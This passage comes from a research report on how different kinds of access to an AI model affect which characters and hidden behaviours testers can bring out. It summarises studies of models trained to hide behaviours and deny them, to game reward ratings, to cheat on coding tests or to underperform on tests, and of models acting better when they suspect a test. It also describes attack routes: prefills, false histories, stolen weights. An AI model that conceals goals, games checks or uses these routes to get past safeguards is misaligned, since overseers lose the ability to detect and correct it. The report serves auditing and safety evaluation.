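Steering also made the answers worse. Their relevance to the question averaged 44.0 out of 100, compared with 78.6 for prompted Llama and 82.4 for prompted GPT-4. Their coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88 for the prompted models. As the researchers strengthened the vector, most behaviours became clearer at first and then faded, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. Portrayals of public figures deteriorated earliest.

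Bas and Novak attribute the results to the difference between dispositions and knowledge. A vector can make a model more flattering or more anxious, they argue, but it does not supply the facts about Marie Curie's life needed to play her. The model must already have those facts, though, since it scored 89.1 on public figures when prompted. Steering may fall short because it compresses a whole person into one direction at one layer. Bas and Novak acknowledge that steering other layers might work better.

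The researchers searched more widely for effective steering than for effective prompts, trying many steering strengths but only one simple prompt template. They also treated refusals as missing data without specifying whose. If they discarded the tested model's refusals, the scores for misaligned behaviours would be too high, because models usually avoid those behaviours by refusing. They didn't report results for steering and prompting together, although anyone who can steer a model can also prompt it.

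The gain from steering also depends on the judge's threshold. If a category counts as reachable when its average score is at least 60, prompting reaches all four categories in the table and steering adds none. With a threshold of 70, prompting misses the misaligned behaviours by less than a point and steering reaches them, so steering adds one category.

Bas and Novak name fine-tuning as a third method but report no results for it.

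### Emotions and traits with fine-tuning included

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared all three methods within the same models. It tested eight emotions and the Big Five personality traits rather than complete characters. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, and three other models showed the same general pattern.

In one emotion test, the model wrote about its feelings, an invented memory or an ambiguous situation, and GPT-4o judged whether the text showed the target emotion. In another, the model chose its current emotion from a list. The table shows some of the results, with fluency scored from 1 to 5.

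| Method | Texts showing the emotion | Correct choice from the list | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with an instruction only | 77.5% | 100% | 4.8 |
| Prompt with examples | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Steering at two middle layers | 74.6% | 98.6% | 4.3 |
| Strong steering at every layer | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred and rejected answers | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 |

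Only strong steering beat the best prompt on written texts, but its fluency fell below 4, which the researchers count as a failure. Neither steering nor fine-tuning beat the best prompt when the text stayed readable.

The results for extraversion depended on the test. Fine-tuned models did well on a multiple-choice personality questionnaire, but less well when they had to respond to realistic situations or when a classifier judged their writing. Steering a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompt on the last two tests. A tester who used only the questionnaire would have overrated fine-tuning and underrated steering.

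Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tested each method separately. Sturgeon and colleagues kept the system prompt in place when they fine-tuned their historical characters, and the model then played them more deeply. Fine-tuning may therefore have a larger effect when combined with a prompt than on its own, although the two experiments differ in model, target and training data.

Combining steering with a prompt has had mixed results. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit personality cues in a prompt consistently overrode steering vectors for the Big Five traits, but in Gemma-3-27B, steering overrode the evil persona's prompt. Which one prevails seems to depend on the model and how the researchers made the vector.

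### The search for hidden behaviours

Some studies give testers different tools and count how often they discover a model's hidden behaviour. In the largest such comparison, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, opposing AI regulation or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Some of these resemble character traits, but none is a whole character.

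The researchers taught each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, through example conversations or through 40,000 invented documents describing a model with that behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, again in two ways, which gave 56 models.

Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the investigator. In every condition it could set the system prompt and hold long conversations, and in most it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if a judge decided that any guess was right. In each condition, Sheshadri and colleagues did 896 runs, 16 on each model.

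| Tool added to chat and the system prompt | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, sampling the user's turn, or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with inputs written by another model | 51.6% |
| Sampling the user's turn, with inputs written by another model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with inputs written by another model | 58.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
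| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Prefilling, sampling the user's turn and text completion did not help the investigator when it had to write the inputs itself. They became the best tools in the study when a second model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time and ran them all.

White-box tools, which read or change the model's internal states, helped with only some of the models. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group, whose models had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. In models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering towards honesty made results worse overall. The researchers had also tried steering with vectors for a pirate and a cartoonish villain, but left them out of the main test because they brought out less evidence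 than the other vectors.

### Why more access produced fewer finds

Sheshadri and colleagues give three explanations for the lower success rates.

The investigator had good tools but used them poorly. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When it could prefill the model's reply, it often wrote openings that the model would probably have produced anyway.

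Tools also distracted the investigator. When it could read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often, and in half of these runs it used its questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. Models steered towards honesty often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, which sent the investigator after false leads.

The third explanation is that an investigator can have useful evidence and not recognize what it means. One model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing code that passes only the given tests. A white-box tool showed activity related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

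Different tools can complement each other, as the results for two behaviours show. The investigator found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs without Petri's summaries and in 37 with them. It found a tendency to agree with users who are wrong in 17 runs without the summaries and in 41 with them. Across both behaviours, it succeeded in about 60% of runs either way. Using the better condition for each behaviour would raise the success rate to 79% (101 of 128 runs), but a tester would need to run both conditions to know which is better.

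The 16 to 22 points gained with generated inputs can't be attributed to prefilling, sampling the user's turn or text completion alone. One call to a generating tool could test a model on 100 inputs, so the investigator got many more answers for the same 25,000 tokens of its own writing. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test a version in which the second model wrote 100 ordinary chat messages, which would have separated the effect of the type of access from that of the larger number of inputs.

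The type of access itself clearly mattered in one case. A hidden behaviour called contextual optimism made a model give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The investigator rarely found it through chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the investigator could have the model write the user's turn, the model produced messages from people who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

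A distracting tool should hinder an attacker who wants a particular character less than a tester searching for an unknown problem, because the attacker already knows what to look for. These results are therefore better evidence about such testers than about which characters someone can deliberately make a model play.

### Secrets and the wording of a prefill

Prefilling worked much better in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, one obeyed a coded instruction in its prompt, and one assumed that the user was a man, or in another version a woman. The researchers then gave a smaller language model the answers, told it what sort of secret to expect, and allowed it only one or a few guesses.

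The table shows its scores on questions that asked for the secret directly. For the word and the user's gender, the score is the percentage of correct guesses, and random guessing would get the gender right half the time. For the coded instruction, it's a similarity score out of 100 for the best of five guesses.

| Method | Secret word | Coded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
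| With many examples of secrets revealed | 1.5 | 18.0 | 56.1 |
| With a prefill | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Sampling the user's turn | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |
| Best method of reading internal states | 4.1 | 52.2 | 87.0 |

Reading the internal states helped less than prefilling, probably because a model can refuse a direct question without representing its secret internally. The difference was clearest with the secret word. When the user asked only for a hint, which the model had to base on the word, reading the internal states raised the success rate from 42.1% to as much as 85.1%. With the other two secrets, the best scores from reading internal states were slightly lower on ordinary questions than on direct ones.

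All three models hid something, but prefilling hardly helped reveal the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to training that strongly suppressed the English word. Prefilling worked notably better when they also prompted the model to give the word in another language.

How well a prefill worked also depended on its exact wording. Cywiński and colleagues tried ten similar openings on each model, using separate validation questions. Every opening scored 98 or more with the coded instruction, and every opening failed with the secret word. With the user's gender, success ranged from 44.6% to 88.0% and averaged 59%. A tester who picked one opening at random would, on average, do only slightly better than a coin flip and might conclude that prefilling adds little. They used the best opening in the main test, where it scored 95.5%.

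The wording of prefills may also explain why they added nothing for the investigator in *AuditBench*. Cywiński and colleagues wrote several openings and kept the best, whereas the investigator had to write its own. Many of the *AuditBench* models had also been exposed to prefill attacks when they were trained not to confess.

### The auditing game with human teams

In 2025, before automated investigators made such comparisons easy to repeat, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had human teams search a model for a hidden objective. They had trained the model to seek high scores from the system that rates its answers, even when users would not want the result, and to conceal this. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams discovered the objective. In a similar game run by Taylor and colleagues, teams with only black-box access couldn't identify models that deliberately did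 badly on tests.

Games like these can show that some combination of tools and skill is enough to find a hidden objective. But with four teams, they can't measure how much any one kind of access helps, because a team that failed may have lacked access, time or luck. The organisers also can't rerun the game with the same people, who now know the answer.

### Comparing the studies

The next table compares these results with those of earlier studies that also tested several kinds of access on the same models. Each gain is the score with the added or substituted access minus the score without it, in points out of 100.

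| Study | Change in access | Outcome measured | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues | Chat to prefill, 115 tries each | Harmful answers, in the larger models listed earlier | +16 to +91 |
| Cywiński and colleagues | Direct question to prefill | Secret guessed | +3, +45 and +83 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Prefilling, the user's turn or text completion added to chat and system prompt | Hidden behaviour found | −1.0 to −0.5 |
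| Sheshadri and colleagues | The same, with inputs written by another model | Hidden behaviour found | +16.1 to +22.5 |
| Bas and Novak | Steering instead of a prompt | Strength of 50 behaviours | −37.7 to +2.9, by category |
| Mishra and colleagues | Steering instead of a forced first token | Answers without a refusal phrase | −0.3 to +91 |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | Fine-tuning on examples instead of the best prompt | Texts showing an emotion | −13.8 |
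| Sturgeon and colleagues | Fine-tuning added to a system prompt | Depth of historical characters | +28 |

Only the comparison by Struppek and colleagues gives both attackers the same number of tries. It measures harmful answers, so its gains of up to 91 points don't show how many more characters a prefill can make a model play.

The steering and fine-tuning rows mix tests that replace one method with another and tests that add a method. Replacing a prompt with a vector can lower the score, but an attacker with the weights would keep the prompt wherever it works better, so the gain from having the weights is zero at worst. Only the row for Sturgeon's fine-tuned figures adds fine-tuning to a prompted character, and those figures were historical people with no malicious traits. That row reports an average score, so it doesn't show how many more characters passed a threshold.

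For several kinds of access, no study here measures how much they add to the range of characters the same model can be made to play. None moves the same persona text from the user's message to the system prompt, and *AuditBench* can't show what the system prompt adds because its investigator could set it in every condition. Researchers have tested prefilling and text completion on harmful answers, secrets or hidden behaviours, but not on a list of characters. None of these studies gave an attacker logprobs or logit bias, so how much those add is unknown even for hidden behaviours.

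## Which access level should a safety verdict assume?

Companies have to decide whether a model is safe to release, even though nobody has measured how many more characters an attacker can make it play with each kind of access. A safety verdict is a claim that a model won't show some unwanted character or behaviour under stated conditions, including the access level. The obvious choice is to assume the access that the model's users have. That access changed a good deal in 2026, because companies removed several features that attackers could exploit. The documents and proposals relevant to this choice mostly concern misuse and dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, rather than sustained characters.

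### What commercial interfaces allow in late 2026

In 2025, Anthropic encouraged developers to prefill Claude's replies. Its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* suggested doing this to keep Claude in character during role-play, among other uses. Anthropic did not support prefilling when Claude reasoned at length before answering.

Anthropic withdrew prefilling with Claude Opus 4.6, launched on 5 February 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. Its models from 4.6 onward return an error if a request ends with a partly written reply. Older models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, still accept prefills.

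Anthropic has given two accounts of why it removed prefilling. Its *Prompting best practices* tells developers that models now follow instructions well enough that most uses of prefilling are no longer needed. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 calls prefilling "a significant avenue for misuse" in earlier models. Both can be true. Removing the feature changed the interface and not the model, so it doesn't show that Opus 4.6 would resist a prefill from someone who ran the weights.

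Developers can still put false replies earlier in the conversation. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 remains vulnerable to a false history in which it appears to have cooperated with misuse, though less so than other models. Newer Claude models have a check for some changes to the conversation. On Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, a request fails if the caller edits an earlier message and then sends back the model's reasoning from a later turn. The check applies only when the caller returns that reasoning, so it doesn't prevent all false histories.

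Anthropic now also allows system messages in the middle of a conversation with Claude Opus 5.5, according to its *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. An attacker who repeats a persona instruction to keep the character from fading could therefore put it in system messages, which models learn to favour. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether this makes characters last longer.

OpenAI's newest models expose little beyond messages and replies. OpenAI's interface did not accept prefills when Li and colleagues tested it in 2025. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for its own customers, listed logprobs and logit bias as unsupported on the reasoning models of August 2025. GPT-6 Astra is the most capable model in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. According to *GPT-6 Astra の概要*, an overview by the reseller CometAPI, it doesn't return logprobs for candidate tokens, and customers can't fine-tune it.

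OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026, it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training until 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Models they have already trained will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying model, so a character trained in 2025 could remain available after the service closes. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that the service covered only o4-mini and variants of GPT-4.1.

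After OpenAI's announcement, Tessl, a software vendor, wrote that business customers could still fine-tune Gemini through Google's cloud service and Claude through Amazon's. The table summarises paying developers' access.

| Model | System prompt | Prefill | Logprobs and logit bias | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models from 4.6 onward | Yes | No | Not among the baseline settings for Fable 5.2 | Through Amazon, for some Claude models |
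| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | No, as of OpenAI's 2025 interface | No | No |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | No | Yes, but a bias no longer alters the logprobs | Active existing customers only, until 6 January 2027 |
| Any open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The baseline settings come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, where the company also tells developers to leave out the temperature setting.

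Even API access comes in several levels. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has verified, while Fable 5.2, which has the same capabilities, needs no approval. Among earlier models, Anthropic ran safety classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and replies) on Fable 5 but not on Mythos 5. On Opus 5.5, the check on edited history produces an error by default only for accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, so two customers sending the same request to the same model can get different results.

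As companies remove these features, outside researchers who depend on the public interface lose them too, but someone who steals the weights is unaffected. The gap between what researchers can test and what a thief could do has therefore grown, even if the models have become safer.

### Arguments for three different assumptions

The reason to assume access only through the deployed interface is that users will only ever meet the characters it can produce. The best argument for this comes from Mishra and colleagues, who warned against treating success with access to a model's internals as evidence of what outsiders can do. A company that ignored the warning might delay a product, or train its model to be needlessly cautious, because of a character that appears only under steering.

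Nobody knows the full set of characters an interface can produce. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues develop that case in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). The 2026 paper argues that sampling replies can't cover the enormous range of possible inputs, so the result depends on which techniques the evaluators try. It also cites the 2024 paper for evidence that tests through queries alone are unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger). Che and colleagues add that, on a test of hazardous knowledge, fine-tuning nearly always did at least as well as the best prompt attack they tried.

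Those who think a safety verdict should assume the attacker can read gradients want this as a safety margin, because a failed search through the chat window is weak evidence that a better search would also fail. They don't claim that ordinary users can read gradients.

For open weights, the argument for assuming fine-tuning is more direct, because the developer can't stop anyone from doing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models to estimate the worst that an attacker could get from them. Charnock and colleagues also consider fine-tuning especially valuable for testing models that users can modify. They report a rule from the AI Evaluator Forum, which has published a standard for outside evaluations, that evaluators should be able to fine-tune a model if users can.

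The support for deeper access comes from a fairly small group. Stephen Casper co-wrote the 2024 paper, the study by Che and colleagues, and both January 2026 proposals on evaluators' access, so their agreement counts for less than four separate endorsements would. The shared authorship doesn't affect the experimental results.

### The cost of missed characters and false alarms

Suppose a company lists 100 characters it doesn't want its model to play, and chat users can reach eight of them. The company's testers find five of those eight through chat. With access to the weights, they find 25 characters on the list, including all eight.

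If the company bases its verdict on the chat tests, it misses three characters. If it treats everything found with the weights as a risk to chat users, it raises 17 false alarms. Let m be the cost of a missed character and f the cost of a false alarm. The more cautious verdict is cheaper when

3m > 17f,

or when a miss costs more than about 5.7 times as much as a false alarm. A company would probably accept that trade for a character that encourages suicide, but not for one that is rude. The costs therefore differ from character to character, and a single access level for the whole list would be too cautious about some and too lax about others.

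The calculation also needs the true number, eight, which testers never know. They know only that they found five characters through chat and another 20 with the weights, and that they did not find the remaining 75. They can report the three groups separately, and the company can focus further effort on the 20. For each one, testers could search harder for a prompt that produces it, or give the steered model's answers to an unsteered copy and see whether the copy stays in character. Some of the 20 would move into the chat group, and the testers would become more confident that the others need the weights.

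This takes more work than running one kind of test, but it avoids choosing between two errors in advance. The 75 still carry some risk. In experiments by Che and colleagues, a multi-turn chat attack sometimes did better than fine-tuning, so a character that testers fail to find even with the weights might still appear in chat.

### The product and the trained model

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate the question of whether a product is safe for its users from the question of which characters the trained model can still be made to play.

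A safety verdict on a product should assume the access its users have, with the company's system prompt and classifiers in place. Tests with more access help testers decide where to look, but the verdict should include a character only if testers can reproduce it through the product.

Answering the question about the trained model requires the weights and a stated amount of further training. The answer matters to anyone who might build another product on the model, to a company worried about theft, and to anyone deciding whether to publish the weights.

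*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging a whole system by one of its parts. This mistake can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is. A model that behaves well with no system prompt may play a cruel character once an application's instructions ask for one. A model that can play a bioweapons expert may sit behind a classifier that stops the character's answers from reaching the user.

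Classifiers protect against some characters much better than others. The classifiers Anthropic describes for Opus 5.5 cover biology, cybersecurity and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Classifiers like these would probably not have stopped the conversations in which models drifted into encouraging delusions or isolation, because those conversations involved none of these subjects. A safety verdict on a chat product can therefore count classifiers as protection only against characters whose words they would catch.

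A safety verdict also depends on which version of the model is tested. Evaluators who look for dangerous abilities often want a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, because that makes it easier to find out what the model knows. But refusal training also affects which characters appear, so a character found in the helpful-only version might not appear in the product.

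White-box methods can also help with the question about the product. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, so the test misses the character that users would meet. To bring Opus 4.6 closer to its state in real use, Anthropic used steering vectors to suppress the internal signs that the model thought it was being tested, and ran most of its key evaluations both with and without steering. By Mishra and colleagues' argument, there is still no prompt that produces the steered states, which is a good reason to run both versions. If the results agree, the steering probably hasn't created a misleading result. If only the steered model misbehaves, the testers have to find out whether that is because it no longer suspects a test or because the vector has disturbed it in some other way.

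The same risk report gives a verdict with a carefully limited scope. Anthropic separates dangerous goals that a model pursues across a wide range of situations from those that appear only in a few. It rules out the first kind with "high but not perfect confidence". For the second, it says it knows of no way to rule out new misbehaviour in untested scenarios, and it expects deliberately planted behaviours to be especially hard to catch. A character that appears only under a particular system prompt is close to the second kind.

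### The access that outside evaluators get

A company that tests its own model can use the weights. Outside evaluators need permission, and the access they get limits the verdicts they can give. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels and match them to the standards in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, companies that sign it should give evaluators "appropriate" access, which they can do in three recognised ways.

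| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send queries, including to helpful-only versions and snapshots from training; read the model's reasoning; switch classifiers on or off | System prompt, excluded and dual-use topics in the training data, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune on the evaluators' own data, change how the software samples tokens, and see logprobs and classifier outputs | Also the methods behind the company's own evaluations, and its sampling settings | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
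| AL3 | Also read and change internal states, use gradients, choose the training objective, and test the classifiers directly | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data, and full internal reports | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for the largest jumps or when the release decision depends on the results. They stress that the code is open to interpretation and that they worked from public information, which may not match the access companies grant in private.

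In practice, evaluators have usually received less than this. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outside evaluators have mostly been limited to querying the model, sometimes with its reasoning included. OpenAI and Anthropic have given government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States more access, sharing several versions of their classifiers, classifier scores and known weaknesses. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

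Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator with logprobs could work out details of the model's design, as Carlini and colleagues did, and one with fine-tuning access could learn how to get past its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of this risk by running the evaluators' tools on company servers, so that the weights never leave, and that AL2 is already feasible. OpenAI's decision to end self-serve fine-tuning makes such arrangements more important, since outside researchers will no longer be able to fine-tune its models as ordinary customers.

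The three levels suit tests of dangerous abilities better than tests of characters. None of the lists includes prefilling or false earlier turns, although both are easy to provide and prefilling has revealed a good deal in experiments on harmful answers and secrets. An evaluator at AL1 may therefore be able to question a version of the model that no customer will use, but not to write the opening of its reply. For tests of characters, a company could add both to AL1 with little risk to its secrets, since neither shows the evaluator anything about the model's internals.

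Brundage and colleagues also propose levels, but theirs measure how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower of their four AI Assurance Levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they can rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two are not yet feasible. Confidence in the audit matters for verdicts on characters because even a test with the full weights gives outsiders little evidence if the company chose the characters, ran the test and reported only the result.

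### Leaked weights, changed interfaces and staff

A verdict for chat users assumes that nobody else gets hold of the model. If a thief copies the weights, the interface's restrictions no longer apply, and the thief can prefill responses and do everything else listed in the last row of the table of commercial interfaces.

How much danger a stolen model adds depends on what the thief could have used instead. Anyone who wants a malicious character can already fine-tune an open-weight model to play one, and the character would probably be much the same. The stolen model adds harm mainly if it is more capable, because a malicious character that can write working attack code is more dangerous than one that only talks as if it can. A company could therefore reserve its most expensive tests, in which testers have the weights and train the model extensively, for models more capable than the open-weight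 models available at the time.

A company's interface changes more often than its model's weights are stolen, and the company controls those changes. Withdrawing prefilling made some behaviours harder to reach in one step, but accepting system messages in mid-conversation may have made others easier. If a company tests with more access than it sells, as well as testing its current interface, it will already have some idea of what a new feature would expose, instead of having to start again each time.

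A safety verdict about users is hardest to apply to a company's own staff. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 inside the company before releasing it, for coding, model training and security work, sometimes with no human operator. Some employees of any AI company can prefill, steer and train its models, so they have the same access as someone who holds the weights. The risk report on Opus 4.6 covers harm the model might do on its own initiative during such work, but excludes cases in which a person intends the harm. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audits include internal use as well as public products. A verdict about which characters employees can reach would be of little use, since with enough training they could reach nearly all of them. Control over who can use the weights, and records of what they do with them, limit the danger from staff.

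### A form for the verdict

For a safety verdict to be checkable, evaluators have to specify the model or product, the attacker's access and budget, the list of characters, the threshold for counting a character as reached, and how long the claim holds. They should also report who did the tests and how hard the testers looked. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings include explicit assumptions and conditions of validity, and lapse automatically when an important assumption fails. Safety verdicts should follow the same rules.

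The table fills in the form for three cases. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the verdict | Consumer chat product | Developer interface | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The app, with its system prompt and classifiers | A dated model version on a named platform and type of account | The published weights |
| Access | User messages | User messages, system prompts in any position, supplied history, and any other setting on offer | Everything, including prefilling, steering and further training |
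| Attacker's budget | One conversation of up to 30 turns | 1,000 conversations | 10,000 conversations, and training on up to 2,000 examples |
| Characters | 100 harmful characters, 20 of them typical of drift | The same 100 | The same 100 |
| When a character counts as reached | In character in at least half of 240 answers, in at least 1 conversation in 1,000 | The same half of 240 answers, with a chance of at least one half within the budget | The same as for the developer interface, with or without a system prompt after training |
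| Tests behind the claim | 3,000 conversations per character | An automated search for prompts, repeated with several methods | The same search, plus prefills, steering and several training runs |
| Valid until | Any change to the model, system prompt or classifiers, or three months | Any new feature or model version, or six months | A better attack appears, or a yearly review |

A character should count as reachable at a much lower probability in the consumer product than through the developer interface, because so many people use the product. If a product has a million conversations a day and a character appears in one of every 1,000, it appears 1,000 times a day, mostly to users who never asked for it. Someone attacking the developer interface usually wants a method that works reliably, so a one-half chance of success within a generous budget is a more sensible threshold there.

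The figure of 3,000 conversations follows from the threshold. If a character appears with probability q in each conversation, the chance of never seeing it in n independent conversations is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives q ≈ 3/n, so after 3,000 conversations without the character, the testers can say with 95% confidence that it appears in fewer than about one conversation in 1,000. The calculation holds only for conversations like the ones they ran. If real users bring up subjects that the simulated users never did, the true rate could be much higher. The list should therefore include characters typical of drift, and the test conversations should resemble real ones, including long talks about distress or the nature of AI.

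If testers ask the judge's 240 questions one after another, the questions may pull the model back towards the Assistant, as requests for explanations did in the insider-trading conversation. Testers can avoid this by copying the conversation at a chosen point and asking each question in a separate copy. Few chat apps would let users do that so many times, so testers need more access than users have, even when their verdict assumes only users' access.

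For the developer interface, the list of permitted actions should come from the documentation on the day of the test. It should name the platform, because the same model can accept different requests on different cloud services. Fable 5.2, for example, rejects an older computer-use tool on every platform except Amazon Bedrock. If the company offers fine-tuning, the fine-tuned models need a separate verdict that states the number of training examples. Otherwise, one customer's training could make the verdict false only for that customer.

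For open weights, the limit of 2,000 examples is a judgement about how much training an attacker will do. It is somewhat above the 1,485 examples that researchers needed to train Qwen-3.5-122B to play a sadist. With 2,000 examples, the verdict for most models would probably be that an attacker can reach many of the 100 characters. A developer could still publish such a model responsibly if it showed that these characters do little more harm than those already available from other open models. To show this, the developer would need to give the other models the same training and compare how harmful they become.

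A developer also can't withdraw an open-weight release. A company that learns of a new attack on its chat product can change the product the same day, and the old verdict lapses with the old version. With published weights, the verdict may change, but the copies stay in use. An open-weight verdict therefore has to account for attacks invented after the developer signs it, which is a good reason to assume an attack budget well above what current attackers need.
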